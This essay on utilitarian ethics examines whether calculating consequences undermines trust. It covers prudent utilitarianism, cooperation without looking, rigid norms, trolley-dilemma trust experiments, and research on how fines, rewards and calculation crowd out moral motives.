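After the collapse, the utilitarian philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell distinguished naive from prudent utilitarianism. A naive utilitarian breaks a rule whenever she calculates that doing so would be best, while a prudent one asks how often such calculations have been right. Since people who talk themselves into fraud nearly always do harm, the prudent utilitarian treats the conclusion that fraud would be best as a sign that she has made a mistake. On this view, good utilitarian reasoning leads to following reliable norms of honesty.

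Invented numbers show how strong the argument can be. Suppose fraud would do the most good in one of every 1,000 tempting situations, and Maya's calculations are right 95% of the time. In 100,000 such situations, she would favour fraud correctly 95 times and wrongly 4,995 times. So when she concludes that fraud is best, she is right less than 2% of the time.

This answers well the charge that utilitarians *ought* to commit fraud whenever it looks beneficial. It also partly answers Williams, because Maya no longer has to forget her theory under pressure. If she remembers it properly, it gives her a reason to distrust the exception she is considering.

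But she has to apply the statistics to herself, and the people most likely to go wrong are those who think they calculate better than everyone else. If Ellison's account is accurate, Bankman-Fried had considered arguments like this and found them unconvincing. Someone who thinks lying and stealing are wrong in themselves can be just as overconfident, but he needs more than a favourable estimate of the consequences to justify taking his customers' money.

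## Why people who calculate are trusted less

Suppose the owners of two cryptocurrency exchanges have never touched their customers' deposits. One has never thought of using them, while the other asks himself every month whether using them would do more good, and so far has always decided that it wouldn't. A customer who knew how each man thinks would have good reason to prefer the first, because the second might reach a different answer next month.

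If people choose partners in this way, someone who calculates well could keep every promise she makes and still lose chances to cooperate because others know she decides by calculating.

### The envelope game

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, modelled this preference as a repeated game between two players. Let the players be Rob, who is selfish, and Tom. Each round has four steps:

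1. Chance sets how much Rob would gain by letting Tom down, and a note of the amount goes into an envelope. The temptation is low with probability *p* and high otherwise.
2. Rob opens the envelope or leaves it shut.
3. Rob cooperates or defects.
4. Tom, who has seen whether Rob looked and what he did, continues the relationship or ends it. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

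When Rob cooperates, he gets *a* and Tom gets *b*. When Rob defects, he gets *L* if the temptation is low and *H* if it is high, both more than *a*, and Tom suffers a loss. High temptations are rarer than low ones, but the loss is so large that Tom would rather have no relationship than one with somebody who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

For example, suppose *a* and *b* are 1, *L* is 2, *H* is 20, and Tom loses 20 whenever Rob defects. Nine in ten temptations are low, and the chance of another round is 0.8. An unbroken relationship then lasts five rounds on average, so it is worth 5 to Rob.

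If Tom leaves only when Rob defects, Rob has nothing to lose by looking. He cooperates in ordinary rounds but defects when he finds a temptation of 20. Tom's average payoff per round with such a partner is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so Tom would do better not to start.

If Tom leaves as soon as Rob looks or defects, Rob can no longer wait for the best moment to defect. Opening the envelope would end the relationship, so once Rob had opened it he would defect whatever he found, for an average gain of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. He would gain 5 by cooperating without looking, so he does that instead.

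| Tom leaves if Rob... | Steady cooperation is an equilibrium if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| defects | *a*/(1 − *w*) is at least *H* | No: 5 is less than 20 |
| looks or defects | *a*/(1 − *w*) is at least *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H* | Yes: 5 is more than 3.8 |

Hoffman and colleagues show that even a small chance that Rob will look is enough to give Tom reason to leave when he does, although Rob has done him no harm. The players don't have to work this out. In simulations that started from thousands of random mixtures of strategies and let the successful ones spread, some populations settled on cooperation without looking and others on permanent defection, which is always an equilibrium in this game. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applied the same idea to people who meet only once.

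Looking does no harm in two situations. If the relationship is worth more to Rob than the highest temptation, he will cooperate whatever he sees. If Tom lost only 5 from a defection, he would average 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per round with a partner who looked, so he could tolerate an occasional betrayal.

Rob's temptations are selfish, and Hoffman and colleagues think this matters. On their account, we want a politician to think carefully about deaths before invading a country, but not about her own chances of re-election. A utilitarian considers the harm to everyone, including her partner, so people might mind her calculations less than Rob's.

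But the equilibrium conditions depend only on what the first player wants, not on why. Suppose Maya, a utilitarian, takes Rob's place, and her payoffs stand for total welfare. The rare temptation of 20 is now a chance to do strangers a great deal of good at Tom's expense. Tom still loses 20, so if he cares mainly about himself, he should want a partner who leaves the envelope shut. Maya then has a utilitarian reason not to look, because a relationship worth 5 is better than a single betrayal worth 3.8 on average.

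She can benefit only if Tom can tell that she isn't looking. Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can look while appearing not to, arguing that questions and hesitation give people away. That is plausible for a colleague who asks how long a paper is before agreeing to read it, but less so for a borrower who has a month to think about repayment in private.

Refusing to consider trade-offs can also harm other people. Hoffman and colleagues argue that people who support a ban on considering some trade-off gain a reputation for being principled, while society bears the harm the ban causes. Their example is euthanasia. If they are right, some rules that nobody may question survive because supporting them makes people look trustworthy, even though changing the rules would do more good.

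### When nobody can check an excuse

Tom may also have to judge someone who has already let him down and says she had a good reason. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) begins with a sign at an Oxford college that asked people to keep off the grass "unless you have a good reason". The sign allowed for someone rushing to hospital, but it also gave anyone in a slight hurry an excuse.

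In the model, people differ in patience, and each knows only her own. Patient people will give up more now to keep a good reputation. Everyone first decides whether to contribute to a public good. A contribution normally burdens the giver less than it benefits others, but for people facing hardship, such as illness, the burden outweighs the benefit. Observers see who contributed but not why others didn't, so some people who shirk pass as hardship cases. Each person then meets a series of strangers, who decide whether to trust her with something she could keep for herself.

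Under a rigid norm, strangers trust only people who contributed, while under a flexible norm they also trust people who seem to have had a good excuse for not contributing.

False excuses can destroy the flexible norm, as an invented population of 1,000 people shows. In Lie-Panis and colleagues' illustration, trusting someone means giving up 1 unit and getting back 2 if she returns the favour, so trust is worthwhile if at least half of those trusted return it. One person in five faces hardship. Suppose 650 people are patient enough to return favours, with the same proportion among those in hardship as among the rest.

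Under the flexible norm, none of the 200 people in hardship contribute, and 130 of them are reliable. Suppose another 160 people shirk and a quarter of them get away with it. The group with accepted excuses then has 240 members, of whom 54% are reliable, so trusting them is worthwhile. If excuses become easier to fake, more people will try them. Suppose 200 now shirk and two-fifths of them get away with it. The group grows to 280, only 46% of its members are reliable, and strangers should stop accepting excuses.

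The rigid norm can survive in the same population. Suppose 680 of the 800 people in normal circumstances contribute, along with 90 of the 200 in hardship, who do so to protect their reputations though it is much harder for them. Of these 770 contributors, 610 (79%) are reliable, so strangers can safely trust contributors no matter how easy it is to fake an excuse.

But a rigid norm also leads people to contribute when doing so does more harm than good. In the paper's illustration, each contribution gives others 0.75, while the contributor loses 0.5 normally or 2 in hardship. Each of the 90 people who contribute in hardship therefore leaves society worse off by 1.25, for a total loss of 112.5. When only a quarter of false excuses succeed, so that either norm could work, 40 more people in normal circumstances contribute under the rigid norm, but this gains society just 10. The rigid norm also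 means that nobody trusts 40 reliable people who were unable to contribute in hardship.

A flexible norm is therefore better where it can survive, but a rigid one is better than no trust at all. Lie-Panis and colleagues expect norms to be flexible among family and friends and rigid among strangers, especially where people think others unreliable. They also expect people to make more allowance for hardship they can see. For example, they point out that pregnant women get seats on public transport more often late in pregnancy than early on, though their needs may be similar at both stages. These examples fit the model, but the paper does not test it against new data.

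Utilitarian excuses are especially hard to check. If Maya doesn't help Tom move because she could do more good at the food bank, Tom would need to know the effects of both choices and her real motive to check her excuse. Even if she is telling the truth, each time people accept such an excuse, it becomes easier for someone like Rob to stay in bed and claim he was helping the poor. Maya should count that effect when she decides, and it gives her a reason to support firm rules among people who cannot verify one another's motives.

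None of the model's conditions for either norm depends on how much a contribution benefits other people. A burdensome rule can therefore last because obeying it shows that a person is patient, even if it does nobody any good. Lie-Panis and colleagues give displays of loyalty as an example.

### Checking the price of a good deed

Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers thought better of people who returned a lost wallet at once than of people who hesitated first. Readers could have been reacting to many things, though, and no money depended on their answers.

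*Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) used a game closer to the envelope model. One player decides whether to help somebody at a cost to herself, and she can check the cost before deciding. Another player then chooses how much money to send her in a trust game. This second player learns how she made her decision in only one of the game's two versions.

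Jordan and colleagues found that people checked the cost of helping less often, and decided faster, when others could see how they decided. They also found that people who helped without calculating were more trustworthy. They concluded that people cooperate without calculating to signal that they can be trusted, not merely to save mental effort.

Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the experiment on helping and planned for 653 decision-makers in each version. They again found that helpers who did not check the cost tended to be more trustworthy, but the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed.

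They also tested punishment, in which a player pays to impose a loss on someone who has treated a third person unfairly. Punishers who didn't check the cost to themselves were no more trustworthy than those who did. But among people who decided *not* to punish, those who hadn't checked were more trustworthy. Punishment is harder to interpret because it can come from spite as well as from a sense of fairness.

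All these players were checking the cost to themselves. Engeler and Raihani ran further experiments in which players could check how much their decision would affect the other person, which is closer to what a utilitarian does. They expected observers to distrust people who checked how much good their help would do, and to approve of people who checked how much harm a punishment would do. The results for helping were mixed, and deliberation mattered more for people who then refused to help. The results for punishment were inconclusive.

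There is fair evidence that people who help without considering what they might lose are more trustworthy, but no comparable evidence that people are trusted less for working out how their actions affect others.

### Trolley verdicts and trust games

Most experiments on trust in utilitarians have instead used a person's verdict on an imaginary emergency as the sign of how she thinks. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a very large stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him.

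Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, told American participants how other people had answered. Some had said it was better to save five lives than one. Others had said that killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences. The second answer is a deontological judgment, meaning a judgment that some acts are wrong even when they would produce more welfare.

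In the first experiment, 195 participants rated the person who rejected the killing as more moral and more trustworthy. Both differences were a little over one standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment. In later experiments, participants played the sender in a trust game and chose how much money to send, up to 30 cents.

A Chinese team ran a similar experiment with 159 participants in 2023 and published it as *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025). Each participant had 10 tokens, and the experimenter tripled whatever they sent. The table shows the average share of their money or tokens that participants sent in both sets of experiments.

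| Experiment | Sent to someone who rejected the killing | Sent to someone who approved of it |
|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, footbridge, imaginary money | 63% | 40% |
| Everett and colleagues, footbridge, real money | 59% | 40% |
| Everett and colleagues, trapdoor, imaginary money | 67% | 56% |
| *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, footbridge | 69% (6.89 tokens) | 37% (3.73 tokens) |

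The real-money experiment matters most among the American ones, because each of its 144 participants played with only one partner. People who see both kinds of partner may guess that the experimenter expects them to treat the two differently. When asked to choose, 74% of the 144 preferred a partner who rejected the killing.

The Chinese participants also played one round before learning anything about their partner, and sent just under 6 tokens on average. Learning that the partner approved of the killing reduced this by about 2.2 tokens, while learning that he rejected it added about 1.1. The distrust therefore can't be due only to extra admiration for people who refuse to kill. It also left the two players with about 6.3 fewer tokens in total, because participants sent 3.16 fewer tokens to partners who approved, and each token sent became three.

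One explanation is that participants disliked the thought of pushing someone with bare hands. Everett and colleagues tested this with a trapdoor dilemma, in which a switch drops the stranger onto the track, and the gap narrowed to 11 percentage points. In a second Chinese experiment, 346 participants had less trust in people who approved of the killing, whether it was done by pushing or with a switch, but pushing again lowered trust more.

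Participants may also want to see reluctance. In another of Everett and colleagues' experiments, with 292 people, some partners said their decision had been very difficult. Participants thought better of someone who approved of the killing if he said this, though they did not send him significantly more money. This fits Hare's remark that he would be a morally worse man if he could lie to border guards without feeling guilty.

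Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets successfully replicated the main American result in 2017, according to *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. They concluded that in games of this kind people clearly trust deontologists more than consequentialists.

How someone answers a trolley problem is a poor guide to whether they are a utilitarian. Everett and colleagues note earlier evidence that people who endorse sacrificing one person to save several are also less averse to harming others in everyday situations where no greater good is at stake. An observer who distrusts someone for endorsing the sacrifice may be reacting to signs of callousness rather than to concern for total welfare.

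### Sacrifice and impartiality

Utilitarianism asks people to accept some harms for the greater good and to care about strangers as much as about friends and family. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) tested reactions to these two demands separately in *The costs of being consequentialist*.

In one experiment, 953 Americans each read one of four dilemmas. Two involved killing: the footbridge case, and a case in which a researcher could find a vaccine by injecting lab assistants with substances that might kill them. The other two involved impartial concern. In one, a woman had to choose whether to give $500 to her grandson for car repairs or to a charity that vaccinates children in poor countries. Participants then played a trust game in which they could send up to 30 cents to someone who had judged the same dilemma, and they rated that person from 1 to 7 in several roles.

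| | Rejected the killing | Approved of the killing | Favoured the relative | Favoured the strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cents sent** | 20.1 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| **As a friend** | 5.59 | 4.31 | 5.39 | 4.78 |
| **As a spouse** | 5.28 | 4.04 | 5.25 | 4.55 |
| **As a boss** | 4.98 | 4.13 | 4.75 | 4.70 |
| **As a political leader** | 4.33 | 3.97 | 4.08 | 4.46 |

People who approved of killing did worse on every measure. People who favoured strangers did worse only as a friend or spouse. Participants thought they would make better political leaders and expected them to return slightly more money than people who favoured a relative.

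It makes sense that friends and spouses are the exception. People want a friend who will help them even when a stranger needs the help more. Railton's Juan, who spends money on visiting his wife when a charity could do more good with it, would probably do well in these ratings. A voter has no claim to such special treatment from a president and may gain from one who doesn't favour relatives.

The money results were weaker than in 2016. Participants sent 2.9 cents less to people who approved of killing, and the difference came from the vaccine case, with no reliable gap in the footbridge case. Everett and colleagues suspected that online participants had seen the footbridge dilemma too often. If so, the large gaps in earlier experiments may have depended on the story being new and shocking to participants.

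A much larger experiment supports the distinction between sacrifice and impartiality. For *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), Jim Everett and an international team had nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries judge leaders by their answers to dilemmas about the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants trusted leaders less if they endorsed sacrificing some people to save a greater number, and more if they endorsed helping everyone impartially.

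Impartial concern is the more distinctive part of utilitarianism, since many other moral views allow some harm for a greater good. On this evidence, caring equally about everyone makes a person somewhat less close to friends and family, but it doesn't make strangers less willing to trust her with money.

### Are the people others trust more trustworthy?

Everett and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people's first reactions to such dilemmas are deontological because of partner choice, in which people choose whom to cooperate with based on how trustworthy they seem. If others prefer partners who refuse to sacrifice anyone, people whose first reaction is to refuse get more chances to cooperate.

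This explanation depends on people who reject the killing being better partners. If they aren't, others should eventually learn to ignore their verdicts. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) therefore measured both how people behaved and how others expected them to behave.

In the first experiment, senders had 20 cents and chose whether to pass it on. If they did, the receiver got 60 cents and decided how much to return. Senders passed on 69% of their money on average when the receiver had rejected the killing and 58% when he had approved of it. The paper's regression estimates this gap at 21 percentage points, so its exact size is unclear. But receivers who had rejected the killing returned 33.2% of what they got, and those who had approved returned 34.4%. Someone who sent 20 cents got back about 19.9 cents from the first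 group and 20.6 from the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The second experiment measured generosity. Each player had 20 cents and could give any part of it to a stranger who had no say. Observers expected people who rejected the killing to give 30% and people who approved of it to give 24%. Those who rejected it actually gave 22%, and those who approved gave 24%. In a pilot study with a prisoner's dilemma, Capraro and colleagues again found no significant difference in cooperation.

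These results count strongly against a large difference in behaviour, but they can't rule out a modest one. Only 72 people played the receiver in the first experiment, and 146 made donations in the second. Capraro and colleagues calculated that, if a difference and no difference were equally likely beforehand, the data from each experiment raised the probability of no difference above 90%. The stakes were also tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that a difference might appear with large sums, or in how people treat members of their own group.

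However, Capraro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who made deontological judgments said they would contribute more in an imaginary four-player public goods game. They were no more trustworthy in the same experiment's imaginary trust game. The public goods result is the only direct evidence here that people who judge by consequences cooperate less, and it comes from hypothetical choices with no real money at stake.

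The findings on helping are nearly the reverse. Engeler and Raihani found that people who didn't check the cost of helping were more trustworthy, but the researchers were less sure that observers noticed. Observers consistently react to trolley verdicts, which are a poor guide to how someone will behave with money, and may miss a better one. Not checking may be the better guide because ignoring one's own costs is itself cooperative behaviour, whereas a trolley verdict is only an opinion.

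### Observers prefer people who agree with them

About seven in ten participants in the American footbridge experiments thought it wrong to push the stranger. So when participants met someone willing to push him, most of them were also meeting someone who disagreed with them.

Everett and colleagues (2016) considered whether people just prefer those who agree with them, and rejected this as a full explanation. If it were, the minority who approved of pushing should have trusted others who approved, but they showed no consistent preference. Of those who thought pushing was not at all wrong, 35% wanted a partner who rejected it, while only 6% of those who thought it very wrong wanted a partner who approved.

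*Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) reports a different result, from a larger sample and a new dilemma. In the dilemma, gas is leaking into a hospital room with several patients, and a doctor can divert it into a room with one soldier. The researchers wrote 32 versions, changing details such as whether the gas was deadly, whether it threatened three patients or ten, and whether the doctor had caused the leak. Each of 930 participants played eight trust games, four with partners who had chosen to save the larger group and four with partners who had not.

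Participants' own views affected their trust far more than any detail of the story. Those who would have diverted the gas rated partners who agreed with them about 1.2 points higher on a five-point trust scale than partners who disagreed, and sent them about 2.7 more credits out of 10. Among those who would not have diverted it, the differences were about 0.8 points and 1.5 credits. Because most participants favoured diverting the gas, participants as a whole trusted utilitarian partners more. Of the story's details, the number of patients had the largest effect.

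The researchers excluded 470 of their 1,400 recruits, mostly for failing a question that they later thought confusing, but including these people barely changed the results. A bigger limitation is that all 32 versions came from one story. However, Bostyn and colleagues found the same preference for agreement in a pilot study of 272 people, which used the footbridge dilemma and a dilemma about flooding a small town to save a larger one. They also point out that in 2016 Everett's team found one exception to distrust of utilitarians. When a wounded soldier asked a comrade to kill him before the enemy could capture and torture him, participants placed more trust in people who approved of the killing.

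Whether participants agreed with the person they were judging therefore explains part of the distrust in the footbridge experiments, but the two teams' results leave it unclear how much. The Chinese experiments can't help, because they adjusted for participants' age, gender and social status but not for their own verdicts.

### What a utilitarian loses

People who visibly calculate damage their reputations. The damage is clearest for those who approve of sacrificing someone and live among people who don't. Yet there is little evidence that people who calculate cooperate less when others give them the chance, so a utilitarian like Maya may lose useful partnerships she would have honoured.

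She has to count that loss like any other. It gives her a reason to keep the envelope shut in dealings where people will mind her looking, and perhaps to keep quiet about her views on trolleys. Keeping quiet is easier, but like the clinic's secret breaches, it is dangerous if people find out.

These experiments mostly tested how people respond to a utilitarian they disagree with, much as Hodgson imagined Smith among neighbours who don't share his theory. They provide much less evidence about a whole society of utilitarians. If Bostyn and colleagues are right, people there would trust one another more because they share a method of deciding. That trust could still be misplaced where people care about their own losses. Ruth, for example, might agree with Maya about trolleys and still regret lending her the money.

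The trust games also didn't let receivers give the money to someone in greater need. They could only return it or keep it. The missing option is the one that would matter most to Ruth, because Maya might spend her savings on patients. An experiment would have to include it to test whether utilitarians would let a partner down for the greater good.

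## When prices and calculation weaken moral motives

People who help without first considering what they would give up tend to be more trustworthy. This may be because trustworthy people don't bother to consider it, or because considering it makes people less willing to help. If the second explanation is right, people who took up calculation would become less cooperative even if nobody else knew how they decided. Utilitarians would then have to ask how their method affects their own motives.

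Economists have mostly approached this question through crowding out, the weakening of moral motives by a price, fine or reward.

### How a fine can backfire

Normally, making an act more expensive makes it rarer. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, argues that a higher price or stricter regulation can also reduce people's inner motivation to do something, and that this works against the ordinary effect of the price. What people do then depends on both:

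change in behaviour = direct effect of the incentive + effect of the incentive on moral motive

Suppose a parent collects her child late from day care whenever the extra time is worth more to her than avoiding guilt and any fine. On a given day, the value of that time is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40 shekels. Without a fine, her guilt is as unpleasant as losing 30 shekels. A fine of 10 shekels may lead her to see lateness as buying the teacher's time rather than failing an obligation to the teacher, so suppose it reduces her guilt to the equivalent of losing 10 shekels.

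| | Guilt | Fine | She is late when the time is worth more than | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No fine** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 25% |
| **Fine, guilt unchanged** | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0% |
| **Fine, guilt reduced** | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| **Fine removed, guilt still reduced** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 75% |

The fine directly cuts her lateness by 25 percentage points, but the loss of guilt raises it by 50, so she is late twice as often as before. A fine of more than 20 shekels would still be better than no fine.

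### The day-care centres in Haifa

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged parents 10 shekels (then about $2.70) for arriving more than ten minutes late, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre per week, calculated from the study's weekly counts.

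| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | Weeks 13–16, last month of the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 12.3 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as generous and felt they shouldn't take advantage of her. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of her time as they liked, and they still saw it as a commodity after the price fell to zero.

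But they also offer an explanation in which nobody has any moral motives. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who were often late, so a selfish parent might have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling her child. She could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst she had to fear, and she still believed this after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

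A third possibility is that lateness spread because it became common. If a teacher already has to wait for one child, a second late parent hardly inconveniences her further. Considerate parents could therefore settle into a pattern where nearly all are punctual or one where many are late, just as the utilitarians may preserve a lawn or ruin it.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres and recorded each family's behaviour. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The families who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness most. This counts slightly against the idea that the fine relieved conscientious parents of guilt, though these families may also have had more to gain from being late.

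Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues found the opposite in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, where they described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked what they would do. In their initial results, fines reduced people's expected lateness, and there was no sign of the change in moral attitudes that Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. This casts some doubt on the moral explanation, but people may not foresee how a fine would change their behaviour over several weeks.

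A thoroughly utilitarian parent should hardly react to a fine like this one. She would already have weighed her extra time against the burden on the teacher, and the fine did not change that burden because the 10 shekels went to the owner of the centre, not to the teacher who stayed late. She would be late more often only if she took the fine as evidence that lateness did little harm.

More lateness isn't always a loss either. If a parent values another half-hour at 30 shekels, and a teacher would gladly stay for 15, both can gain if the parent pays the teacher to stay. A utilitarian would then welcome a market replacing the moral practice. The outcome in Haifa is much harder to defend, because the teachers worked more evenings for no extra money.

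### Paying people to do the right thing

Rewards can backfire too. In 1997, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported on surveys asking Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research, 50.8% of 305 residents were willing when the researchers didn't mention money, but only 24.6% were when they offered compensation. In another survey, of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the offer made no difference.

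These were survey answers that committed people to nothing, but they should worry utilitarians more than the day-care results. Someone who accepts a waste site without payment may think that it has to go somewhere and that her community has no special claim to be spared. This reasoning is close to impartial concern for everyone's welfare, so the offer of money may have weakened the motive that utilitarians want people to have.

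The size of a payment sometimes matters a great deal. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Some were also promised 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those promised 0.1 shekels did worse than every other group, including those promised nothing extra.

A much larger study found a similar pattern in recycling. After the Swedish central bank decided to withdraw the half-krona coin in 2010, the deposit on drinks cans gradually rose from half a krona to one krona. In *Extrinsic rewards and crowding-out of prosocial behaviour*, Wollbrant, Knutsson and Martinsson followed returns at 485 shops for 42 months, covering about 27 million decisions. As the average deposit rose, people returned more cans until it reached about 0.7 kronor, then fewer until about 0.85, and then more again.

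The dip was larger where more people voted for the Green Party, as one would expect if the reward was displacing environmental motives. In an area with an average Green vote, the dip was about 1,100 cans per shop each month, or 3% to 6% of what shops typically took back. However, the deposit rose steadily over more than three years, so other changes in that time could have contributed to the pattern.

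One explanation Wollbrant and colleagues consider is that a reward makes a good deed weaker evidence of good character. If Maya recycles without being paid, she and her neighbours can take it as a sign that she cares, but if she is paid, she may be doing it only for the money.

Wollbrant and colleagues call the research on crowding out inconclusive. They point out that a study comparing only two levels of reward could find a rise or a fall in the rewarded behavior, depending on which two levels it compared. Several studies found, for example, that rewards increased blood donation.

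In *Is Liberal Society a Parasite on Tradition?* (2011), the economist Samuel Bowles gives a rough count of 43 experiments besides the Haifa study in which incentives crowded out ethical motives, and ten in which they seemed to strengthen them. These counts don't measure how often incentives backfire outside experiments, because researchers don't choose their experiments at random and may publish surprising results more readily.

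Some of these experiments give clues about the cause. In a trust game with German students, senders could threaten to fine receivers who returned too little. Receivers returned less when senders made the threat, and more when senders could have made it but chose not to. Only a third of senders declined to make the threat, and they earned 50% more than the rest.

Another experiment used the dictator game, in which one player divides money with a stranger who has no say. In Accra, players gave 30% less when an onlooker could pay to fine them for being unfair. Without the onlooker, players who attended a church or mosque more frequently gave larger amounts, but this difference disappeared when the onlooker was present. Across the 15 populations in the study, players' need for money affected their choices only when they could be fined. Bowles infers that the threat of a fine made people treat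 the decision as an economic one, to which their religious teaching did not apply.

A penalty can also express shared disapproval. In an experiment Bowles describes, groups of Americans playing a public goods game voted on whom players could punish. No group let players punish high contributors, most eventually let them punish low contributors, and contributions were high. Frey also reports that letting people vote directly in referendums tends to raise civic virtue. The notice in Haifa, by contrast, came from management and gave parents no say.

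### Does doing sums make people selfish?

Fines and rewards give people new private reasons to act. A utilitarian who calculates has been offered no such incentive, so the research on crowding out may not apply to her. Wang, Zhong and Murnighan (2014) studied a closer case in *The social and ethical consequences of a calculative mindset*, testing whether calculation alone makes people behave worse.

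Students read either a tutorial on calculating the value of investments or a short history of the industrial revolution. They then played a dictator game with $10, which they were led to think was unrelated. Those who had done the calculations were more than three times as likely to keep all the money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Number Crunching May Make People More Selfish* (2014). In a second experiment, participants who had done calculations lied to another player for money twice as often as those who had not.

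Wang and colleagues found that ordinary maths problems from a graduate entrance test had a similar effect to a lesson about investments, so the lesson's effect may not come only from making people think about profit. In the last of their five experiments, they tested whether calculation makes people more selfish by increasing utilitarian judgments and dulling their emotions. Players who looked at family photographs beforehand were slightly less selfish, but the difference was not significant.

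Utilitarianism recommends splitting the $10 equally rather than keeping it, because an equal split does the most good when the players are equally well off, as in the trust game. So these students did not become better utilitarians, even if they became more willing to endorse utilitarian verdicts.

The results suggest that calculating might change a person's motives without her noticing. Maya may begin by asking what would do the most good, but if working with numbers dulls her sympathy for Ruth, she may not notice that her answer suits her own interests. Hare expected people to "cook" their calculations under stress, and dulled sympathy would be another cause.

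But the experiments measured behaviour just after a short task, with small sums at stake, so they can't show whether people who calculate every day become more selfish or get used to calculating. Participants also were not asked to calculate the other player's welfare, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

In *How "Organization" Can Weaken the Norm of Reciprocity*, Belmi and Pfeffer (2015) used five experiments to test whether people feel less obliged to return a favour in an organisation than in a personal relationship. They suggest that a calculative mindset is one reason for a weaker sense of obligation at work. People may also assume that a colleague who helped them was just doing his job, in which case they would owe him less whether or not they were calculating.

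### Quick and slow decisions

A more general claim is that people are cooperative by instinct and become selfish when they stop to think. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) supported this claim in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* with ten studies, in which people who decided faster tended to cooperate more. On this view, people learn from everyday life that cooperating benefits them, because they meet the same people again and those who cheat suffer for it. When they reflect on a single anonymous game, they realise that neither is true there.

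People who decide quickly might simply be more generous, so the important experiments made some participants hurry and others wait. In one, participants who had to decide quickly contributed 8.6 percentage points more of their money to a four-player public goods game.

Twenty-one preregistered replications did not find this effect. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined them and found that people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait.

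About two-thirds of those told to hurry missed the deadline. When the researchers left out everyone who had broken the time limits, the hurried group appeared to contribute 10.4 points more. But leaving these people out can create a difference where there is none. Suppose half of all players always give 80% and the other half always give 40%, so the average is 60% however long they have to decide. If 24 of 50 generous players meet the deadline, but only 10 of 50 less generous ones do, those who remain give 68% on average. Nearly everyone told to wait can comply, so that group still averages 60%.

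Smaller studies have continued to produce conflicting results. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) designed tests to avoid these problems and again found more cooperation under time pressure. A later experiment, *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions and weak social heuristics*, found the reverse, with people contributing 6.5 units out of 10 when they had to wait and 6.2 when they had to hurry.

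Reviews of the wider evidence suggest that any general effect of encouraging intuition is tiny. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combined 22 studies with more than 12,000 participants and found almost no overall effect on altruism. Experiments that tell people to rely on emotion instead of reason are an exception, increasing cooperation by about 15 percentage points on average. But there are only a few of these experiments, and participants may guess from the instruction what the experimenter wants.

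Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, reviewed research on cooperation, honesty and several other kinds of moral behaviour. He concluded that intuition mainly favours self-preservation, leading people to avoid being harmed, to avoid harming others (especially when they might get hurt too), and to dislike having less than other people. Reflection might therefore make people more willing to harm someone for a good purpose without making them less willing to share.

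The evidence no longer supports the claim that thinking generally makes people selfish. But it doesn't show that explicit calculation is harmless, because people made to wait before deciding may not calculate anything. The effect of reflection should also depend on people's goals, since in a public goods game it gives a selfish player a reason to keep her money and a utilitarian a reason to contribute.

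### Does liberal society live off traditions it destroys?

If incentives weaken moral motives, a society that relies on incentives everywhere might slowly lose the trust it needs. Bowles examines an old version of this worry, which he calls the parasitic liberalism thesis. According to this thesis, markets and other liberal institutions depend on honesty, a work ethic and public spirit, which people learn from families, religion and custom, but liberal societies weaken those traditions and so destroy the values they depend on. Bowles lists Edmund Burke among the thinkers who held related views.

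He also quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought no society could work if everyone followed only their own "utilitarian ends". Schumpeter meant selfish ends, so his warning isn't about people who try to increase everyone's welfare.

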